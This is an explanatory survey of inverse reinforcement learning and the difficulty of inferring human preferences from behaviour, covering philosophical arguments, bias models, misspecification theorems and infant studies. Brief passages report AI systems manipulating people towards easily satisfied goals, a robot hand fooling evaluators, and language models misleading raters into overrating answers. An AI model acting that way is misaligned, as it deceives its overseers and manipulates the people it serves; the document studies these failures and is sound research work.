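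The comparison with physics is weaker because a wrong theory there can be harmless if its predictions are right. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The theory is silly, but an engineer who believed it would still launch satellites correctly. Two explanations of Ana's behaviour can also make all the same predictions, but a machine that acts on the wrong one may do the opposite of what she wants.

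Kokotajlo expected Occam's razor to rule out the negated pair as a needlessly complicated version of the original. But a planner that picks the lowest reward is no more complicated than one that picks the highest, and a list of negative numbers is no longer than a list of positive ones, so the negated pair may be no more complex than the original.

### Looking inside the brain

An observer who could see how Ana's brain produces her behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself, might be able to reject some pairs as false descriptions of the mechanism. Neuroscientists have found neurons whose firing rates track how much an animal or person values an option. If Ana's brain computes a high value for peanuts and then selects the option with the highest value, it seems unreasonable to insist that she hates them.

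Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the mechanism can matter, and give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this decision, yet they lead to the same action. The calculations behind it differ, so someone who could read them might be able to tell whether she wants money or Bob.

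They add that this works only if the observer knows what each part of the calculation means. A variable labelled "probability of winning" is easy to interpret, but neurons have no labels. Scientists call a signal "value" partly because it rises when people choose something, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value. Someone who believed that Ana chooses what she dislikes could call the same signal "dislike".

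Even knowing exactly how a simple agent works can leave us unable to tell what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent may like the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may always have liked the second, in which case the switch frees it from a social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. All three accounts fit the mechanism equally well.

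Real brains have far more structure than this agent, so brain data could rule out many more explanations. But that structure may not include a single reward function. Some neuroscientists argue that a person can prefer an orange to an apple without the brain ever assigning a number to either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that representing values with a utility function neglects the possibility that some values cannot be compared on one scale.

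### How people manage it

People routinely infer what others want, and they mostly agree. For example, anyone who sees Ana holding her stomach after a phone call can tell that she didn't want the stomach ache. This might suggest that the information must be there for a machine to find.

The strongest version of this objection comes from a reader called Veedrac, answered in Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Veedrac grants that a reward function and its negative are equally simple as mathematical objects, but argues that the same is true of temperature. We could use larger numbers for colder things, and fire would still be hotter than ice. Likewise, a person who prefers a happy life to one of pure agony does so whatever numbers we assign. An observer who understood minds well enough to know what agony is would not confuse someone who seeks happiness with someone who seeks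 agony and keeps failing.

Armstrong argues that having preferences is an interpretation we place on an agent. Humans tend to make the same interpretation because we evolved a shared capacity for empathy, which leads us to treat other people as roughly like ourselves. Since we agree with one another, our conclusions seem like obvious facts. To someone with this capacity, an angry god is an easier explanation of thunder than electromagnetism is, although a program simulating anger would be far longer than one simulating electromagnetism. A superintelligent machine without it could predict humans perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says it "would not be wrong."

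This last claim is hard to accept if suffering is a real feature of the world, as Veedrac thinks. But the practical conclusion is the same either way. If there are facts about what Ana wants, the observer finds them by knowing something about minds, not by fitting pairs to her policy. People's success at working out what others want shows that such knowledge exists and that people share it. That success is weaker evidence that we could do the same for an octopus or a machine, whose mind may be very different from ours.

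Asking Ana doesn't avoid the problem, since her answer is part of her behaviour too. If she complains that she shouldn't have finished the bowl, the greedy pair implies only that she wanted to complain. The observer can treat the complaint as evidence of a mistake only by assuming that people usually mean what they say about their wants.

### Normative assumptions

That is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about what counts as wanting or erring that behaviour alone cannot establish. They end their paper hopeful that a few well-chosen assumptions of this kind, combined with enough data, might be sufficient to infer the rest.

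One reader of Armstrong's work suggested that a handful of obvious examples would do much to narrow down the possible pairs. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, presumably wanted the sandwich more. This rules out the anti-greedy pair and the negated one. Armstrong replied that excluding a few bad pairs is easy but leaves a vast number of others, many of them still simpler than the sensible one. He argued that giving enough examples to exclude them all would in effect mean writing out the person's reward function by hand. The reader was not convinced, and neither had a formal result to settle the question.

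Armstrong later proposed drawing richer assumptions from the comparisons people constantly make in their heads, as when Ana imagines the afternoon with a stomach ache and finds it worse than the afternoon without one. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he calls these comparisons partial preferences, and each belongs to the mental model in which the person made it. His procedure sorts them by level, since people also have preferences about their preferences, and combines them from the top level down into a single utility function. If Ana wishes she didn't crave peanuts, that wish can reduce the weight of the craving. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the machine does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method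 of combining.

Other assumptions concern how people can be influenced. Suppose an advertisement leads Ana to buy a kilo of salted peanuts. If the observer assumes that she is always rational, the advertisement either informed her or changed what she wants, and either way she is now getting what she wants. If the observer assumes that advertisements can interfere with her judgement, she may have bought something she never wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine which gives even a small probability to the first assumption may have a reason to manipulate people. It could push Ana towards a goal that is extremely easy to satisfy, on the slim chance that satisfying it really is good for her. It has reason to do so if the potential reward is large enough and the new goal doesn't conflict much with her old ones. Their model doesn't account for a person's right to make up their own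 mind, a gap they acknowledge.

Current methods of training AI systems on human feedback also depend on an assumed model of how people form and express preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people.

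### Karl and the principle of charity

Philosophers worked on a very similar problem long before IRL existed. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles and how he would move in any circumstances. We must work out from these facts alone what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts could determine the mental ones at all, and was not looking for a practical method.

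His solution was a set of common-sense principles. The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The principle of charity requires us to interpret him as believing and desiring what we think he ought to, given how his experiences differ from ours. For example, if he grew up eating raw eel, we can interpret him as liking it. Other principles connect his beliefs to his language, for instance by assuming that he tries to speak truthfully. Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) addresses a narrower version of the problem, in which an interpreter must work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their sentences together, because the evidence does not reveal either separately.

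These principles play the same role as normative assumptions. The anti-greedy pair violates the rationalisation principle, since hating peanuts is no reason to eat them. The indifferent pair gives Ana no reasons at all. The greedy pair fully satisfies the rationalisation principle but conflicts with charity, because hardly anyone would want a stomach ache from a bowl of peanuts they barely noticed eating.

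Armstrong treats these assumptions as choices that we make for a purpose and must somehow build into a machine. Lewis instead treats them as part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean, so a state that makes Karl avoid peanuts whenever he can is not a desire for peanuts. If someone proved that two different interpretations both fit all the known principles perfectly, Lewis would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a different tradition, beginning with W. V. Quine, which holds that there can never be one uniquely correct way to determine what another person means and believes.

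If the principle of charity requires us to interpret people as sensible, it is hard to see how we could discover that they are not. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, answers that charity guides a first approximation, which we can later revise. An observer might begin by assuming that Ana eats what she wants, and attribute mistakes to her only when that assumption no longer explains her behaviour well. Lewis also accepted that some people fit no interpretation perfectly. His example is a compulsive thief, whose confused desires allow several compromises between the principles of interpretation, none clearly the best.

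In his 1983 postscripts to *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis adds that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. Lewis argues that if a certain electrical state means that a particular number is in the memory in every other calculator of the same model, it means the same in the faulty one, even if the fault stops it from having its usual effects. By the same reasoning, if a certain brain state leads most people to stop eating, and Ana is in that state but carries on eating during a call, we can say that she wanted to stop and failed. This lets an observer recognise mistakes that Ana's behaviour alone could never reveal. But our conclusions about her then depend on whom we count as her kind, and Lewis admits that there may be no single right answer.

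### The easy version is hard too

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, reached a similar conclusion without any theorems. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this simplified version wide open.

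Christiano argues that whether an accurate model of human behaviour is enough depends on what the inferred reward is for. If a machine only has to match human experts, a more accurate model of their behaviour is always better. But if it has to make better decisions than they do, even a perfectly accurate model is useless by itself, because it reproduces their mistakes along with their successes. The machine also needs a model of human error to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought", he writes. Designers can't train this model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

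This explains why IRL can work well for choosing a route and still fail at harder tasks. Drivers are close enough to rational that a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano doubts that the same approach could guide a machine that designs a city or runs a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.

He is also less confident than Lewis that a good answer exists. He suspects that the most principled answer to what the human brain is really optimising would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to maximise on their behalf. Progress in cognitive science might produce a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question is not well defined.

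## Modelling human error, and what happens when the model is wrong

Psychologists have described many of the mistakes that people regularly make. An observer can write one of these biases into the formula that links reward to behaviour, then run the inference as before. If the person has that bias, the observer no longer has to explain the resulting mistakes as things the person wanted.

A model of human error has to include the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still doesn't finish in time. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long things take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who blames impatience may conclude that the student enjoys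 writing late into the night. A machine that acted on the second conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences using a model that allowed for two kinds of error, both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. With an ordinary discount factor, each extra day of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 will still prefer to wait when the thirtieth day comes. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k is the strength of the bias. At k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, so the person plans to wait. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth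 100 and the $110 is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100.

Their main example is a walk to lunch. To put numbers on it, suppose a doughnut has a reward of 6 for Alice, a meal at the vegetarian café has a reward of 11, and each block she walks counts as one step of delay, with k = 1. A doughnut shop is 3 blocks away. The café is 5 blocks away in another direction, and the shortest route to it passes a second doughnut shop after 4 blocks. At the start, the café is worth 11/6, or 1.83, and the nearest doughnut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café is worth 11/2, or 5.5, so she goes in and has a doughnut.

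A model in which Alice makes only random mistakes explains this badly. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The model with hyperbolic discounting explains it well, but only for a narrow range of rewards. With these distances, the café's reward must be more than 9, or she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop. It must also be less than 12, or she would have walked past the second one.

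Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her lapses, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop. If the detour makes the walk 6 blocks, the café is worth 11/7, or 1.57, still slightly more than the nearest doughnut.

A false belief could also explain Beth's detour. If her route passes a noodle shop that is closed today, she may have set out for noodles thinking the shop was open, then settled for the café. The method therefore updates a prior over combinations of rewards, beliefs, discounting, noise and type (naive, sophisticated or neither), as in Bayesian IRL.

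### How the inferences compared with people's

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which places were open, and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The explanations they rated most plausible were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

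The last experiment showed three walks by one person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, and 27 of 50 people (54 per cent) agreed. The two figures are close, but a split of 27 to 23 could easily arise if everyone were guessing.

Agreement with human judgement is also a limited test. It can show that a model interprets behaviour as people do, but people could be wrong about what the walker wants. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

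### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from behaviour, using a neural network. Because behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's reward in some tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

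The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its design imitates the standard way of solving the forward problem, which is to apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Once the network predicts how the person plans, the observer can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

The researchers first trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In a separate version without known rewards, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 observed policies.

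All the people in these tests were simulated. They moved around grids of 196 squares, 7 of which carried rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each of the six types came in two versions, with and without softmax noise. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a machine would earn by planning with the inferred reward.

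| What the network learned or assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect planner | 67% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 80% |
| Learned the planner, without known rewards | 86% |
| Learned the planner, with known rewards | 90% |

Learning the planner raised the score by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with assuming softmax choice. When no rewards were known, the method had to assume that people are close to optimal, because without initial training on a perfect planner its score fell to 3 per cent.

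A neural network plans only approximately, and in many cases this lowered scores more than learning the bias raised them. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, an exact calculation scored 98 per cent, while the learned planners scored between 86 and 89. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners for every biased person without noise, even though it ignored the bias. But it failed badly with noise, scoring 9 per cent for an otherwise perfect planner with softmax noise, compared with 91 for the learned planners. In these grids, ignoring noise was often a much worse mistake than ignoring bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine data with some knowledge of human biases.

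### When biased behaviour reveals more

Alice's lapse is more informative than an unbiased choice would be. Because she gave in to temptation, an observer who knows her bias can place the café's reward between 9 and 12. If someone who didn't discount at all walked to the café, the observer would learn only that its reward is above 6.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many kinds of bias can make behaviour more informative about preferences. They represented each bias as a change to the Bellman equation. For example, a lower discount factor makes a simulated person short-sighted, and exaggerating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. They then simulated people with these biases in 20 small random environments and told the observer exactly which bias each person had. Given enough data, the observer learned more from a biased person than from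 a perfectly rational one, at some strength of every bias except one based on how people perceive gains and losses. Moderately strong optimism was the most informative.

A simulation of drivers merging into traffic shows why. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they rewarded speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Those who planned only 3 steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Their behaviour provided about one of the two bits of information needed to tell four equally likely rewards apart.

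The observer gets this benefit only by modelling the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues found that when the observer assumed softmax choice for people who were biased, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For instance, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes softmax choice will conclude that they don't value the larger reward much more than the smaller one.

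An approximate model was often good enough. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed softmax choice. In Alice's case, an observer who takes k to be 0.5 instead of 1 will put the café's reward between 8.4 and 9. This is too low but still higher than the reward for a doughnut, so the observer correctly infers that she prefers the café.

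These results also come entirely from simulations, because an experiment with real people would have no known reward to check the inferred one against. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that a robot can learn more from them.

### Which errors are harmless

A real observer's model is always at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which modelling errors an observer with unlimited data can make without drawing false conclusions about the reward.

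Under softmax choice, getting the noise scale wrong changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which still ranks all policies in the right order. With any other error in the model, the whole ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

The softmax model can handle many more kinds of mistake if the observer needs only the best policy in the same environment. People can then make mistakes in any pattern, provided they take every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, because the observer will infer that the most common action is the best. Ana's ordinary afternoons with the peanuts meet this condition, but her phone calls don't, because she usually finishes the bowl during a call. The condition is a fairly precise version of the idea that random mistakes do much less harm than systematic ones.

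A model that assumes people always choose perfectly has no such tolerance. In all the standard models, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to an inferred reward whose best policy differs from that of the true reward. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a slight error would make the ranking only slightly wrong, and left the question for later work.

### A small error in the discount factor

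Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can leave the inferred reward no closer to the truth than an unrelated one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that rank all policies in the same order are at distance 0, and rewards that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. Two unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that in every environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

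For example, suppose Ana is considering a demanding evening course. The course has a reward of −895 this year and 1,000 next year, and staying at home has a reward of 0. Her discount factor is 0.9 a year, so the course is worth −895 + 900, or 5, and under softmax choice with a noise scale of 1 she signs up 99 per cent of the time. An observer knows about the 1,000 but thinks her discount factor is 0.91. To explain the same choices, the observer infers that the course has a reward of −905 this year, because −905 + 910 is also 5.

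As long as the observer keeps using 0.91 here, the two errors cancel and the predictions are right. But if they learn her true discount factor and combine it with the inferred reward, the course is worth −905 + 900, or −5, and a machine using those numbers would advise her to stay at home.

The decision flips because two large rewards nearly cancel. With larger rewards, a smaller error in the discount factor could also flip it, and the theorem allows rewards of any size. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so nobody could expect to know Ana's discount factor to within 0.01. An observer may be able to avoid the problem by ruling out some rewards in advance. If only one step can have a reward other than 0, for instance, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

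Errors in the dynamics can be just as damaging. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these steps, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1 for trying to move right. If the rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed, the agent behaves identically under both functions.

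On a dry grid, where the agent never slips, the first reward function favours moving right and the second favours moving left, so they are at distance 1. If an observer watches the agent on the slippery grid but believes the grid is dry, any reward they infer must be at least 0.5 away from one of these two, and either could be the true one.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny mismatch between the assumed and actual behaviour can almost reverse the inferred ranking, even when the discount factor and dynamics are right. In the simplest case, this does little harm because the person barely cares which option they get. They choose peanuts over an apple 50.1 per cent of the time, when the observer's model predicts 49.9, and would lose almost nothing in absolute terms if given an apple. The distance counts this reversal as much as any other because it measures how much the person could lose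 relative to the gap between their best and worst policies. Errors in the discount factor and the dynamics are more worrying because they can reverse choices that matter a great deal.

### The case for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too proved that a tiny bias can cause a very large error in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. But the bias in their proof distorts the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice.

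They then proved that under certain assumptions the error shrinks as the model improves:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the person's behaviour diverges from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when the person's choices single out one reward more sharply. The main assumption, strong log-concavity, requires c to be above 0. Roughly, it means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this rule, but many of the natural biases they simulated were consistent with it.

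They also showed that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or the dynamics. This limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9, it allows a D of 4.4, which is nearly as large as the D of a model that gives a 1 per cent chance to something the person always does.

Results in simulation and in a test with real people were both much better than this worst case. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Hong and colleagues started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually mixed in a policy copied from the volunteers. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more human, and small errors in the model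 never led to a terrible estimate.

This is encouraging, but the whole reward was a single number. The improved models also came from copying the players, so the test doesn't show how an observer would find a better model of people in a task where nobody knows what they want.

### Why the conclusions differ

The evening course illustrates the disagreement. The observer inferred a reward of −905 for taking it when the true reward was −895, an error of about 1 per cent. Hong and colleagues would call this error small because they measure the error in the numbers that make up the reward. Skalse and Abate measure how the reward ranks policies, and this error reverses the ranking of going and staying.

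Hong and colleagues chose their measure of the distance between rewards because they accept that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so they couldn't put a bound on how badly a machine would perform without knowing where it would use the reward. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be extremely close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

The two teams also make different assumptions about how much can be learned from the data. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and treat the ambiguity from potential shaping as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real cases. Their result on the discount factor depends on shaping, because a shaping that is harmless at one discount factor changes the ranking of policies at another. Hong and colleagues' positive result also concerns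 average errors, while Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case.

Both sets of results can therefore be true. An observer who already knows nearly everything about the reward, and needs only the position of a landing pad, can reasonably expect a better model to give a better answer, but a better model isn't guaranteed to help an observer who starts with almost no idea of what a person values.

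### Options the observer gets wrong

An observer who doesn't know that the apples have run out will overestimate how much Ana prefers peanuts. A mistake about her options can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose Ana can have either peanuts or a packet of crisps, which are much saltier, and she takes the peanuts. She has chosen the less salty snack. But the observer has never opened the cupboard where the crisps are kept, and sees an apple on the table without knowing that it belongs to a colleague. The observer therefore thinks Ana chose peanuts over an apple, infers that she likes salty food, and buys her crisps.

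Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error in general and found that it can be catastrophic. A better model of human bias would not help in Ana's case, because she made no mistake.

### People who act to teach

People may also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ana might take peanuts every day for a month, even on days when she would rather have an apple, to make sure that the office manager keeps buying them. If the manager assumes that she always takes the snack she wants, he will overestimate how much she prefers peanuts. If he expects people to exaggerate and corrects for it, he will underestimate the preferences of anyone who was just eating what they liked.

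*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares these two mistakes, treating learning as a game in which the human and the robot share a payoff. A literal human does what is best for the task, while a pedagogic human acts to teach a robot that takes people literally. The paper proves that a robot that expects teaching from a literal human always does worse than one that takes a pedagogic human literally.

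If an observer can't tell whether someone is teaching, it is safer to assume that they aren't. When a human is literal, the robot does best by taking them literally, so expecting teaching can't help. A pedagogic human chooses whatever behaviour will teach the literal robot most effectively, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal human.

### People who misjudge what an AI did

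Many AI systems learn from people's ratings of what the AI did, and people can be wrong about what they are rating. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the evaluators gave it good ratings. In 2024, researchers found that language models could mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

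Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the observer should model what the evaluator believes happened. Suppose the robot hand is only in front of a ball, but an evaluator believes it is holding the ball and gives it a rating of 10. An observer who takes the rating at face value will assign the 10 to placing the hand in front of the ball, while one who knows what the evaluator believed will assign it to grasping and can then train the robot to grasp.

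In their model, people value behaviour for its features, such as whether the ball was grasped and whether it was damaged. The rating is a weighted sum:

rating = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (reward for the feature)

The true value of the behaviour is the same sum, calculated using the features that are really present. If the observer knows the ratings and the beliefs, they can try to solve for the rewards and then calculate the true value of anything the AI might do.

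This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the evaluator believes every grasp they see is gentle, and rates each one 10. Grasping might have a reward of 10 and gentleness a reward of 0, or grasping might have a reward of 2 and gentleness a reward of 8. Both possibilities fit the ratings, but a rough grasp would be worth 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

One video that the evaluator believes shows a rough grasp would settle the question, even if the grasp was actually gentle. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed occurred. The beliefs don't have to be true, as long as the observer knows what they are.

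That condition is hard to meet because nobody has a list of the features a person uses to judge an AI, or a record of their beliefs about each one. Lang and Forré show that an approximate belief model can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts people use. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing this proposal to future research.

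## When the same outcome is good for one agent and bad for another

After a month of watching Ana, the observer knows that she likes peanuts and orders a large bag for the whole office, but Ben is allergic to them. The observer inferred Ana's preferences correctly, then made the mistake of using her reward function for Ben. Collecting more data on Ana, observing her in a second environment or modelling her errors better would not have prevented this.

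The most direct objection to carrying a learned reward over to another agent is that the second agent may want to avoid what the first one seeks. A machine that acts for the second agent using the first agent's reward can then do more harm the better it maximizes that reward.

### Better or worse than going without

The objection requires precise definitions of "good" and "bad", which the sign of a reward alone doesn't provide. In a single choice, adding 100 to every reward changes nobody's behaviour, but it turns a reward of −50 into 50. Behaviour only shows how an agent ranks outcomes against alternatives, so a positive reward has to mean that an outcome is better than going without it, and a negative reward that it is worse.

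Even for Ana, the record of her choices doesn't show whether she likes either snack. She chose between peanuts and an apple every day, and if the noise scale is 1, her choices imply that the utility of peanuts is about 1 higher. She may like both, or she may dislike both and take one only because refusing would seem rude. To find out, the observer has to see what she does when she can skip the snack.

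Skipping the snack has a reward of 0. If peanuts are worth 2 to her and an apple is worth 1, softmax choice predicts that she will take peanuts on 67 per cent of days, an apple on 24 per cent and nothing on 9 per cent. If peanuts are worth −1 and an apple is worth −2, she will take nothing on 67 per cent of days, peanuts on 24 per cent and an apple on 9 per cent. The ratio of peanuts to apples is the same in both cases, so we can distinguish the cases only by how often she skips the snack.

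The baseline also has to be the same for everyone. A two-hour flight delay is bad compared with leaving on time but good compared with a cancellation, so two people who seem to disagree about the delay may just be using different baselines.

With skipping as the baseline, peanuts might be worth 2 to Ana and −50 to Ben. The objection doesn't require a common scale for comparing these values, only that Ana ranks peanuts above nothing and Ben ranks them below. This reversal differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair, which gives an opposite explanation of the same person's behaviour. Ana and Ben behave differently, so offering them peanuts would reveal the difference in their preferences.

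Such reversals have at least four causes. In each case, the learned reward function leaves out a variable that didn't change while the observer was watching.

| Cause | Example | Variable to add |
|---|---|---|
| Different tastes | Ana likes salty food and Ben doesn't | The person's tastes |
| Different bodily condition | Water is good for a thirsty animal and bad for one that has had too much | The state of the body |
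| Self-referring reward | Ana wants to drink coffee, and a robot that copies her wants it for itself | Who the outcome happens to |
| Rivalry | One chess player's win is the other's loss | How much each agent gains or loses when the other does well |

### Different tastes

Ana likes salty food and Ben dislikes it. A single formula could describe both of them: reward = w × saltiness, with w = 1 for Ana and w = −1 for Ben. But an observer can't learn Ben's w from Ana's choices, however many they record. They have to watch what Ben eats, ask him, or see his face when he tries a crisp.

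Very young children seem not to use this variable. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) offered 14- and 18-month-olds a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, looking delighted by one and disgusted by the other. She held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

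When she had liked the crackers, about three quarters of the children in each age group who gave her anything gave her crackers. When she had liked the broccoli, 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, but only one of eight 14-month-olds did. The others gave her crackers, as if she shared their reward function.

The first condition could not have exposed this mistake, because a child who thinks everyone likes crackers will give the same answer as a child who has noticed that the experimenter likes them. Similarly, testing a learned reward only on people who share the original person's tastes will make the reward look more reliable than it is.

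The result for the youngest children depends on only 8 infants because most of that age group gave the experimenter nothing. Overall, 68 per cent of the 14-month-olds and 30 per cent of the 18-month-olds did not respond. The average for the 18-month-olds also hides a difference by age. When the experimenter had liked the broccoli, the older half gave her the wrong food 8 per cent of the time and the younger half 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

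*The Child as Econometrician* explains the change with a model that economists use to predict what consumers will buy. In this model, people follow softmax choice, but each person can weight an option's features differently. A simpler version gives everyone the same weights. *Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) points out that the simpler version explains most of what an infant sees, since most people do prefer pizza to lima beans. A rational learner would start with it and switch only after seeing enough disagreement.

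If so, showing infants people who disagree should make the switch happen earlier. Doan and colleagues first gave 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months the broccoli test or a version with other foods, and only 15 passed. The other 40 then watched two adults react to toys and food. 20 infants saw the adults like different toys, and 20 saw them like the same ones. Immediately afterwards, 7 infants in each group passed a new food test. A day later, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement passed, compared with 7 of the 20 who had not.

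The first part of this study supports the original finding about younger infants. The training result is weaker evidence because the groups were small and differed on only one of the two tests. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) also say that the wider evidence on how children come to understand preferences is conflicting.

Children's own wants continue for years to interfere with their judgments about what others want. Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff (2010), in *Preschoolers' understanding of others' desires*, asked children to choose a gift for their mother when her preference differed from theirs. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds, but all three age groups did better if they had already got what they wanted.

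### Learning from someone with opposite tastes

Adults can learn from people whose tastes are the opposite of their own. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) scanned 43 people as they watched two other players choose between slot machines that dispensed food. The participants already knew that one player had similar tastes to theirs and the other had very different ones. They never saw what the machines dispensed. On a third of the trials, they chose a machine themselves.

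The participants knew what each player liked and had to infer what the machines contained, which reverses the usual problem in IRL. Suppose a machine mostly gives out crisps, which the participant loves and the other player hates. The player will avoid the machine, and so will a participant who copies the player. But a participant who works out why the player avoids it will choose it.

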